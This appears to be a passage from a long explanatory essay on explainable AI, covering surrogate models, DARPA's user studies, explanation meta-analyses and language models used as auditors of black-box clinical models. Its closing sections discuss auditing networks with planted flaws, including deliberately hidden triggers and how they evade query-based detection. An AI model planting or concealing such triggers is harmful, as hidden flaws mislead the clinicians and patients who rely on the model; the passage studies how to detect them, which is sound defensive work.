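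Suppose the system writes, "I moved left because a car was coming." Its input includes the position and the move, but not the calculation behind the agent's choice. It would write the same sentence for the same move whether the agent tracks cars or has memorised a winning sequence. The second kind of agent is a realistic possibility, since Danesh and colleagues found that fixed sequences of actions could match the scores of several Atari-playing networks.

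Falsehood doesn't distinguish a rationalization from an idealization, because every idealization contains something false and a rationalization, such as the sentence about the car, may happen to be true. The designer's intentions don't distinguish them either. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) points out that explanations can harm users even when the designer means well.

A better criterion is whether the explanation would change if the system worked differently. LIME queries the black box, so if a lender's system stopped using income, the weight on income should fall. The Frogger sentence changes only if the position or the move changes. An idealization gets some details wrong but still depends on how the system behaves when conditions change, whereas a rationalization depends mainly on what sounds reasonable to people.

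The same criterion works for human explanations. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects a technical improvement and blames the budget, when the real reason is fear of what the change would do to the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but if an employee finds the money, the manager will still reject it.

By this standard, some explanations that researchers compute from the black box itself are close to rationalizations. Hatherley and colleagues note that some methods give reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

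A rationalization can still be a useful guess. To test the sentence about the car, a researcher could remove the car from the game and see whether the agent still moves left. If the agent stays where it is, she has evidence that the car mattered. That evidence comes from the experiment, and the sentence only helped her choose which experiment to run.

Some researchers would judge the sentence less harshly. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, describes a social-constructivist view on which the value of an explanation lies in the sense a person can make of it. The study treats both faithful accounts that nobody can use and friendly stories that have little connection with what the model did as failures. A friendly story might be enough for a spectator who wants to follow a game of Frogger, but it would not be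 enough for an operator who has to decide whether to send an unmanned vehicle out again.

### How the answer depends on the question

Whether an approximation explains a system depends on what the user wants to know. A surrogate is most useful for "what if" questions. If an applicant asks whether a higher income would have got her the loan, only the output of the lender's model matters. The answer is the same for any two networks that always give the same outputs, even if they work differently inside.

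Müller and colleagues provide a tool for such questions. It finds the box an animal belongs to and the nearest box on the same measurements that has a different label. The boxes are guaranteed to be correct only for recorded animals, so a user should run the altered measurements through the network before trusting the answer. This check takes one query, and after it the surrogate's average fidelity no longer matters for that case.

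Explaining why a system produced a particular output is harder, and the difficulty depends on how much detail is needed. An applicant may only want to know whether her income or the fraud check led to the refusal. Investigators can use a surrogate to find out if they have included flagged applicants among their queries and tried changing each factor separately. An engineer who wants to know which part of the network caused an error needs access to its internals. The Frogger sentences can't be treated as answers to either kind of question until someone tests them.

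A surrogate is often not the best evidence of whether a user may rely on a system. Oh describes the philosopher Juan Durán's view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its steps. A doctor could reasonably rely on a system with a long record of success on patients like hers, even without an explanation.

An approximate model is still useful because it can reveal a reason to distrust the system. For example, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a diabetes model showed that a fungal nail infection lowered a patient's predicted risk. Finding no such fault is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, since the approximate model may have left the fault out. A fluent sentence about an approaching car is even weaker evidence, because it would sound just as sensible if the agent had memorised its moves and was about to fail when the traffic changed.

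## Whether people predict and use the system better

DARPA judged an explanation by its effect on the person who received it. Even a surrogate that closely matched a system would fail this test if studying it did not help an analyst notice the system's mistakes. The programme therefore needed experiments on people, and its psychology team worked out what to measure.

### Measures that can disagree

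Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the team's paper on measurement, discuss four effects on users:

- **Satisfaction** is how far users feel that they understand the system.
- **The mental model** is what they actually believe about how it works and what it will do. Researchers can test it by asking for predictions, diagrams or explanations in the user's own words.
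- **Appropriate trust** means relying on the system where it does well and doubting it where it does badly.
- **Task performance** is how well the person and the system do the job together.

The team hypothesised that satisfying explanations improve the mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Each of these effects can fail to occur. People often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so they may be satisfied with an explanation that has taught them little. Hoffman and colleagues also cite research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

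Users who trust a system more can also perform worse with it. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 cases. A user who accepts every answer gets 80 right, while a user who trusts it less and corrects ten of its errors gets 90.

### What the programme learned about testing

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900, and the other 10,800 worked alone, some on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers and evaluator called user studies the gold standard for assessing explanations. They also concluded that no single method of explanation suits everyone, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a review board.

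The programme's organisers dropped their plan to compare the teams on common problems because they thought it more valuable to try many approaches on many problems. The Naval Research Laboratory instead scored the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants and analysis. This may well have produced better studies, but it left no direct comparison of model induction with DARPA's other two strategies.

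DARPA had also asked the psychology team to build a computational model of explanation and check it against the developers' results. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. These helped researchers design their studies, but developers could not use them to calculate whether a particular explanation would help a user.

### Early tests of LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues had already tested LIME on people in 2016. In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

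At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In other tests, people used LIME's explanations to choose the better of two text classifiers and to improve a classifier by removing misleading words.

The answers about snow are good evidence that the students learned what was wrong with the classifier. The fall in trust is weaker evidence, because the students judged only a bad classifier. An explanation that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same fall.

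Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's behaviour instead. They call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. This is a looser requirement than Lipton's, because the person doesn't have to work through the model's calculations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes their two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that researchers have to hide the model's answer in a forward test, because participants could otherwise copy it.

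Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors, on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the output of models that classified tabular data, and a method based on prototypical examples helped in the counterfactual tests. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so a developer who chose a method by asking users which explanations they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

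### Bayesian teaching

In Bayesian teaching, the Rutgers team's method, the user does the induction, using a few selected training examples to work out how the classifier will behave.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested this on image classification. In one of their cases, a classifier labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The method explains the label with two photographs of flagpoles and two of barns. For a photograph *x* and the classifier's label *y*, it gives each possible set of four examples *E* the probability

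P(*E* | *x*, *y*) = *L*(*y* | *x*, *E*) / Σ *L*(*y* | *x*, *E*′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate sets. *L* is the probability that a modelled learner who has only these examples to go on would give the photograph the same label as the classifier. The learner works this out by comparing how well the photograph fits each pair:

*L* = fit with flagpoles / (fit with flagpoles + fit with barns).

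If the fits are 0.6 and 0.1, *L* is about 0.86. The researchers counted a set as helpful if *L* was above 0.8. Each photograph has roughly 100 billion possible sets, so they searched about a million.

The method depends on the modelled learner resembling a person. As the learner, the researchers used a version of ResNet-50, the same network they were explaining, on the grounds that it predicts human labels well. They also made heat maps with a procedure they describe as mathematically equivalent to RISE.

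#### The experiment

The study analysed data from 631 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The researchers told them that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 images, participants predicted which of two labels the robot would give, without learning whether their prediction was correct. The classifier was right on 50 images and wrong on 100. Fifteen groups saw different combinations of category names, examples and heat maps.

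The table compares 76 people who saw no explanation with 66 who saw helpful examples and heat maps. It shows the percentage of the classifier's answers that each group predicted correctly.

| Images | No explanation | Examples and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5 | 44.0 |
| All | 49.8 | 55.0 |

People who saw no explanation predicted the classifier's answers no better overall than a coin toss. Rather than guessing, they mostly chose the label they thought was true, apparently assuming that the classifier would give the same one. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. A person who recognised every image and always projected would predict all of the classifier's correct answers and none of its errors. The effect of familiarity supports this account, since with familiar categories people predicted the classifier better when it was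 right and worse when it was wrong.

The explanations worked partly by making people expect more mistakes in general. People who saw them chose the true label less often both when the classifier was right (79 per cent of the time instead of 85) and when it was wrong (56 per cent instead of 67). The gap between these two rates, which measures how well people could tell the classifier's successes from its errors, widened from about 18 to 23 percentage points. They therefore learned something about the classifier, but less than the figures for its errors alone suggest.

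The overall benefit also depends on how often the classifier fails. If it were right nine times in ten and the rates in the table stayed the same, the explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from about 80 per cent to 75. They would raise that share only if the classifier were wrong more than about 36 per cent of the time. An analyst might still want the explanations, because missing an error can be far worse than checking a correct answer.

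Across all the groups, the improvement on the classifier's errors came from the heat maps. Showing examples made no significant difference on average. Helpful examples worked better than randomly chosen ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong. Choosing examples by Bayesian teaching therefore helped people confirm correct answers, which is useful when the categories are unfamiliar, but there is little evidence that it helped them catch mistakes.

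### How people read a heat map

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), also at Rutgers, produced a computational model for one kind of explanation. They proposed that a viewer starts with her own belief about the image. She then compares the heat map with the one she would have drawn to justify each label. In symbols,

P(*c* | map) ∝ P(*c*) · exp(−λ(1 − *s*)).

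P(*c*) is her estimate, before seeing the map, of how likely the classifier was to choose label *c*. The similarity *s* is 1 if the map matches the regions people would mark for that label, and λ sets how quickly her belief falls as the match gets worse.

Suppose she gives "toaster" a probability of 0.7 and "quill" 0.3. If the map's match with "quill" makes the exponential term four times as large as it is for "toaster", her probability for "quill" rises to (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7), or about 0.63.

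To test the theory, the researchers asked some people to mark the regions that mattered for each label on 89 images. Another 41 people predicted the classifier's answers without heat maps, and 46 did so with them. The theory's predictions of how well people would do on each image had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the results. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, although people must mark up every image before it can make predictions.

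The maps raised the share of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, and slightly lowered it when the classifier was right. On 33 of the 89 images, people did worse with the map than without it. The theory suggests how this can happen even when a map is accurate. If the network recognises a toaster from a feature that no person would point to, a viewer who sees that feature highlighted may conclude that the network classified the image as something else.

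### Charles River's four lessons

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes what Charles River Analytics and its partners learned from explaining game-playing agents. One lesson was that explanations must suit the user, the task and the time available. The team's first scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II needed an agent so sophisticated that users without a background in AI could not learn enough about it in the hour allowed.

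Druce and colleagues also found that some successful agents have no general strategy to explain. Their agent for the Atari game Amidar appeared to dodge enemies skilfully, but they could not get sensible explanations of its moves. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. The agent had learned good moves for familiar situations but no general rule for choosing between moves.

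The team also learned that an accurate causal model is not enough to explain a decision, because many changes could have altered the decision and somebody has to choose which to mention. For example, if flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, although either could have watered them. The team found no general way to automate the choice of which changes to mention.

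Their last lesson was that users form badly wrong mental models, which are hard to correct. In the final study, people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II defended a base and could hand some of their soldiers to an AI helper. The researchers designed the helper to fail in about a third of the attacks. One hidden rule made it stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

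Some participants decided after a few failures that the helper was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others treated it as a person, with remarks such as "It is scared of the big enemies." Some understood a correct explanation and still rejected it, because no human would fail that way.

Explanations from the team's causal models improved participants' mental models and their scores. They learned when to use the helper and how to avoid its failures, for example by drawing enemies out of the bottom left. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement before participants saw the explanations.

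This result is encouraging because people had to use what they had learned. But the paper does not give effect sizes, and everyone used the helper first without explanations and then with them, so practice may have contributed. The explanations also came with a tutorial in which participants read them aloud and discussed what they meant. The result is evidence for explanations combined with careful teaching, and users who only see an explanation on screen may benefit less.

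### False explanations and misread ones

A user can make a wrong prediction because the surrogate is inaccurate or because she misreads an accurate one. Suppose a high earner trusts a surrogate that leaves out the lender's fraud check, so she expects approval but is rejected. She read the surrogate correctly, but it was wrong. A local surrogate might correctly show that income was decisive for applicants very like her. If she concludes from this that income decides every application, she has misread it.

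A test that records only whether people predict the system correctly cannot separate the surrogate's errors from users' misreadings of it. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a system on 90 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, and users interpret the surrogate correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, users will predict the system correctly 74 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The second term covers cases where a misreading cancels the surrogate's mistake. Perfecting the surrogate would raise the figure to 80 per cent, while perfecting users' interpretation would raise it to 90 per cent.

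Researchers should therefore also ask users what the explanation implies and compare their answers with the surrogate's predictions. They need a third question about whether users believe the explanation, because some of Charles River's participants understood a correct explanation but dismissed it, and a more accurate surrogate would not have helped them.

False explanations that satisfy users are the most worrying, because they produce the "ersatz" understanding that critics of post-hoc explanation warn about. Hase and Bansal's finding on ratings suggests that asking users how much an explanation helped would not reliably reveal this problem.

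### Do explanations improve decisions?

The best recent summary of how explanations affect decisions is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people made classification decisions. It measures effects in standard deviations, so if people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean an improvement of 0.9 points.

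| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit evidently came from the AI's predictions. The explanations added little, and in the most careful studies their effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The type of explanation did not account for the variation between studies. The effect was 0.11 for feature scores, such as those from LIME and SHAP, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

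These averages are good evidence against expecting an explanation to improve decisions by default. They do not show whether explanations help people predict a system, because Haag excluded studies that tested this. Haag also excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task, to prepare people for the next one. Charles River used explanations similarly, as training between games, so its positive result is compatible with Haag's.

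The effect on trust is also modest. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, so explainability accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust. A good explanation of a bad system should reduce trust, so a higher correlation would not necessarily have been better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring people's performance and how well they recover from the AI's errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

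Measuring trust alone can be misleading. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. An exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The Rutgers heat maps, by contrast, made people expect more errors. One possible reason is that a heat map can show that a network's prediction depends on something absurd, whereas a fluent paragraph can make a wrong answer sound reasonable.

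## Large language models as the black box and as the investigator

The language models that write persuasive explanations are black boxes too. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret, so outsiders can only query them and can't build replacement models like Anthropic's. These queries are harder to use than those to a credit model, because both the question and the answer are free text.

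### Surrogates for text

A surrogate needs features. A credit model comes with a fixed list of them, but a language model's prompt can be any text of any length, so investigators have to choose the features. They could use words, sentences or facts about a person in the prompt, and each choice leads to a different explanation.

Local methods also need a neighbourhood of similar inputs, and text has no obvious one. Deleting "not" from "do not list the side effects" reverses the request, while rewording the whole sentence may preserve its meaning. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) makes small edits to a prompt and measures their size by Word Mover's Distance, which is how far the words of one text must move, on a map of word meanings, to become the words of the other. This is better than counting changed words, but such maps place words with similar uses close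 together, so "safe" and "unsafe" can still count as similar.

The outputs are just as hard to work with, because investigators can't subtract one paragraph from another and must decide what counts as the same answer. A language model also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If a tenth of the variation in the replies is random, no formula that gives one answer per prompt can have an R² above 0.9. Averaging repeated replies helps, but investigators must pay for each extra query.

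Two groups made the problem manageable in 2026 by asking much narrower questions.

### A formula for medical predictions

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate people's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They invented 20,000 patients by drawing each of 20 risk factors, such as age and blood pressure, at random from a broad range. Each prompt described one patient and told the model to reply with only a percentage. The researchers collected ten replies per patient from each model and fitted a linear regression to them. Its weights show how many percentage points each factor adds to a model's estimate.

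They did much the same for kidney function, with one reply per patient. The inputs were age, sex, race and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Here they fitted the form of equation doctors use, in which race multiplies the estimate.

| Effect on the model's estimate | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, on cardiovascular risk | +14.6 points | +8.3 points | +4.9 points |
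| Current smoking, on cardiovascular risk | +5.4 points | +6.1 points | +2.6 points |
| Black rather than white, on kidney function | +15.3% | +22.7% | +0.8% |

The figures for race are the most useful result. A standard equation from 2009 raised estimates of kidney function by 15.9 per cent for black patients, and its 2021 replacement dropped the adjustment after scientists had rejected its basis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a larger adjustment than the 2009 equation. Overestimating kidney function can hide disease and delay treatment. These figures are better evidence than anyone outside the company had about COMPAS, because Han and colleagues could query the models and sampled race independently of the other inputs.

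The formulas for cardiovascular risk fit less well, with an R² between 0.68 and 0.88. Randomness in the replies may explain some of this, but a straight-line formula also fails for people at low risk. For a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a blood pressure of 120/75, the published weights for GPT-4 give a ten-year risk of about −12 per cent.

Han and colleagues also tested the GPT-4 surrogate on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank health study. The surrogate was slightly better than a standard calculator at ranking who would have a heart attack or stroke, scoring 0.736 against 0.727, where 0.5 is chance. They treat this as support for the surrogate's explanations, but it measures how accurately the surrogate predicts outcomes rather than how closely it matches GPT-4. They also see an advantage in the surrogate's estimates varying smoothly, while the language models' own estimates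 cluster around certain values. Smooth estimates are an advantage in a risk calculator, but they hide the clustering, which is part of how GPT-4 behaves.

The GPT-4 formula is also over a thousand times faster than GPT-4, so a hospital satisfied with the formula could drop the language model for this task, as the first half of Rudin's dilemma suggests. But the formula covers only one question with one form of reply, so it does not show what the model would do if a doctor described the same patient in her own words or asked for advice on treatment. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers would have to repeat the queries to learn anything about their successors.

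### Which sentences of a prompt mattered

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, allowed free text but asked only which sentences of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the reply. Their surrogate scores replies instead of writing them. It is an energy-based model, a network that gives a prompt and a reply a low score if they belong together and a high score if they don't. It learned from the language model's real replies and from false pairings, such as part of one prompt with part of the reply to another. A second network then learned to select the prompt sentences that best fit the chosen sentence, with a penalty for selecting many.

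On prompts of about 15 sentences, LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt. The new method used 20,000 queries in training and none afterwards, so it uses fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts.

In the main test, a language model wrote a biography from a list of facts about a person. The researchers ran the model again with only the selected facts, then with only the others, and scored how well each new biography preserved the chosen sentence. The table gives the first score minus the second for Llama 3.1 8B, so higher is better.

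| Method | Logical support | Similar meaning | Probability of the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in the prompt and reply | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The surrogate did better than chance and better than Llama's own account of what had influenced it. But LIME beat the surrogate on all three measures, and simple word matching beat it on two. Rezaee and colleagues give most weight to logical support because the other measures favour methods that look for shared words. That is reasonable for open conversation, but when a model has to turn listed facts into a biography, shared words are probably good evidence of which fact it used. Their claim that the method beats self-explanation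 fails for Gemma 2 9B, whose own account scored 0.289 on logical support against the surrogate's 0.228.

For ordinary questions, nobody knows the correct weight for each part of the prompt. One user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the reply, which talked about a box of cookies, the new method assigned 82 per cent of the weight to the instruction to explain simply. Two language models that judged the same case assigned it 0 and 20 per cent. The instruction clearly had some influence, but no measurement shows how much. Even a correct list of influential sentences would not show what the model did with them. Researchers must also train a new surrogate for each model and kind of task.

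### Functions with known descriptions

Language models have had more success as investigators. In its call, DARPA had hoped for techniques that use abduction. A language model can form a guess about a black box, choose queries to test it, revise the guess and describe the result in English. Unlike the Frogger sentences, this description depends on how the system responds to queries.

To check whether the descriptions are right, researchers need black boxes that they already understand. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 such functions. One returns a country's capital, unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". Others do arithmetic, rearrange letters or respond to words on one topic. For some functions, a language model acts as the black box by following a hidden rule, so one language model investigates another.

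The investigator chose the inputs, saw the outputs, and then wrote a description of the function, a short program or both. The researchers ran the programs on test inputs. They scored each description by giving it to another model, which had to pick the function's real behaviour from three examples. The best investigator, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It tended to get the general behaviour right but miss local exceptions like the one for South America, which is a serious weakness in an auditor.

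Sometimes the investigator had the right data and still got the answer wrong. One function stays at 9.7, falls steeply to 0.7 between about 4 and 8, and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 queried it at every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but wrote that the fall happens between −6 and 0. Running GPT-4's program on the recorded inputs would have revealed the mistake.

By 2025 language models had become better investigators. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 96 hidden systems, including circuits, ciphers and game opponents, with 10 or 20 rounds of exploration. OpenAI's o3 performed best, scoring over 70 per cent on most of the easy systems and about 40 per cent on most of the hard ones. The models still struggled to choose queries that would improve their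 guesses efficiently.

### An audit with planted flaws

A hidden function in a benchmark is tidier than a model trained on real data, which contains odd patterns that nobody planted. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, therefore used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes from 25 facts about each patient: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. They made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy:

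- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The flaw subtracts 1 from the log-odds for patients such as women with hemianopia, a loss of half the field of vision. This would turn a predicted risk of 30 per cent into about 14 per cent.
- **A reversed risk factor.** If age raised the predicted log-odds by some amount, it now lowers them by the same amount.
- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

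OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without being told which were flawed. Its only tool ran code that could get the audited model's predictions for invented patients. Each audit had to produce a surrogate formula, a list of problems and a list of unexpected medical relationships, in a form that a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the audits before the first run. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

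Astra's surrogates had an average R² of 0.976 against the models they imitated. A surrogate that an analyst fitted in a standard way scored 0.959. Both did worst on neural networks, at 0.941 and 0.925.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent. It missed the smallest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws, but they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to plan its own search and supply its own medical knowledge. A short program would therefore be enough for a hospital that knows what it is looking for.

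#### Too many problems

Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models:

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: present, but smaller than the preset limit | 412 |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

In all, 60 per cent failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10 per cent. They sorted the failures into these three groups only after seeing the results, but the distinction is fair. Most of the failed reports described something the model did, and only 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the program could not find. Models built from decision trees produced especially long lists, because their predictions change in small steps.

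In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw came first on the list. This would greatly help a user who knew that the model had a serious flaw. But Astra also listed problems in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those the program could not find the first problem listed. A user therefore can't assume that the first item is real, and should have a program check every report before reading any.

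The unexpected medical relationships did worse. Astra listed 601 in the clean models, and 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of factors. After Liu and Yang discarded relationships that failed a check on the original patients, the figure rose to 33 per cent, about the same as for a routine statistical scan of the data. Much of what Astra found in the models was noise they had learned, so an accurate account of a model was again unreliable as evidence about the disease.

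### Auditing with and without the weights

Liu and Yang repeated the audit of the two clean neural networks with the weights available to Astra's code. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Six audits with the weights are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the result matches their earlier study of simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights, *Computation, not weight access* (2026). In that study, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts when it could run code, and it did as well from predictions alone as with the weights.

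Without code, access to the weights was much less useful. Astra could read networks of 353 weights reliably but not networks of 3,457. When it failed, it had often worked out how the network responded around one typical patient and applied the result to all patients, in effect using a local surrogate as a global one.

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, again without running code. But it cleared only 2 of 5 healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. Querying the networks also exposed most kinds of flaw faster than reading their weights.

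The audits examined which outputs follow from which inputs, and querying the network shows this directly when queries are easy to run and the inputs are few. Weights are still useful for explanation when queries cannot identify the answer, as with the lender's network that counts conditions and the one with three detectors. They also matter for repairs. Of the tasks in Liu and Yang's earlier study, Astra did worst at correcting a network by editing its weights.

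### A formula with 128 terms

Astra's surrogates for the stroke models had a median of 128 terms, and the analyst's had 42. The 86 extra terms raised R² by 0.017, or about 0.0002 each. The objective for global surrogates penalises complexity, so it favours the analyst's formula if the penalty per term is more than 0.0002 of R². Liu and Yang did not compare the two at equal length, so the analyst might have matched Astra with a longer formula.

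A person can understand any one of the 128 terms. But about 25 of them typically multiply two inputs, and others take effect only above some threshold. A doctor who wanted to know the effect of age would have to find every term that contains age and add them up for a particular patient. She would be more likely to read Astra's written summary. The R² of 0.976 is for the formula, though, and nobody scored the summary.

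A formula that only a machine can use is not yet an explanation by DARPA's standard. Liu and Yang did not test whether their surrogates helped anyone. They describe the surrogates as something people can test, rather than as accounts a clinician could read at a glance.

The formula could still be the basis for explanations. A program could use it to pick out the few terms that mattered most for one patient, or to find where a new version of a model differs from the old one. These shorter accounts would contain specific claims about the model's outputs, which a few queries could check. It would then matter less that the investigator is itself a black box, because a claim that passes the check is right regardless of what produced it. But these checks would not reveal anything the accounts leave out.

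### What the planted flaws do not test

The audit gives only limited evidence about omissions. Astra's prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it named the three kinds of problem to report, and every planted flaw was one of these. Nearly all the flaws were large, and Astra missed the smallest reversal. Each under-predicted subgroup contained at least 6 per cent of the patients. The lender's fraud check, which changes the decision for 1 per cent of applicants, would be harder to find.

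A deliberately hidden flaw could be even harder to find. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks to mishandle requests with a missing structure (an organ that the plan refers to but nobody has outlined) when the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. About one in 400 of their random test requests met both conditions. Claude found this trigger in one of the three networks by reading the weights. An auditor who could only query the network could find it by trying many volumes while keeping a structure missing, but would first need a reason to try that combination.

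The stroke models also had only 25 inputs, all with names and known ranges. A language model has no fixed list of inputs, and any phrase in a prompt could trigger a hidden flaw. Astra's success with the stroke models is therefore weak evidence that it could find such a flaw in another language model through queries alone.
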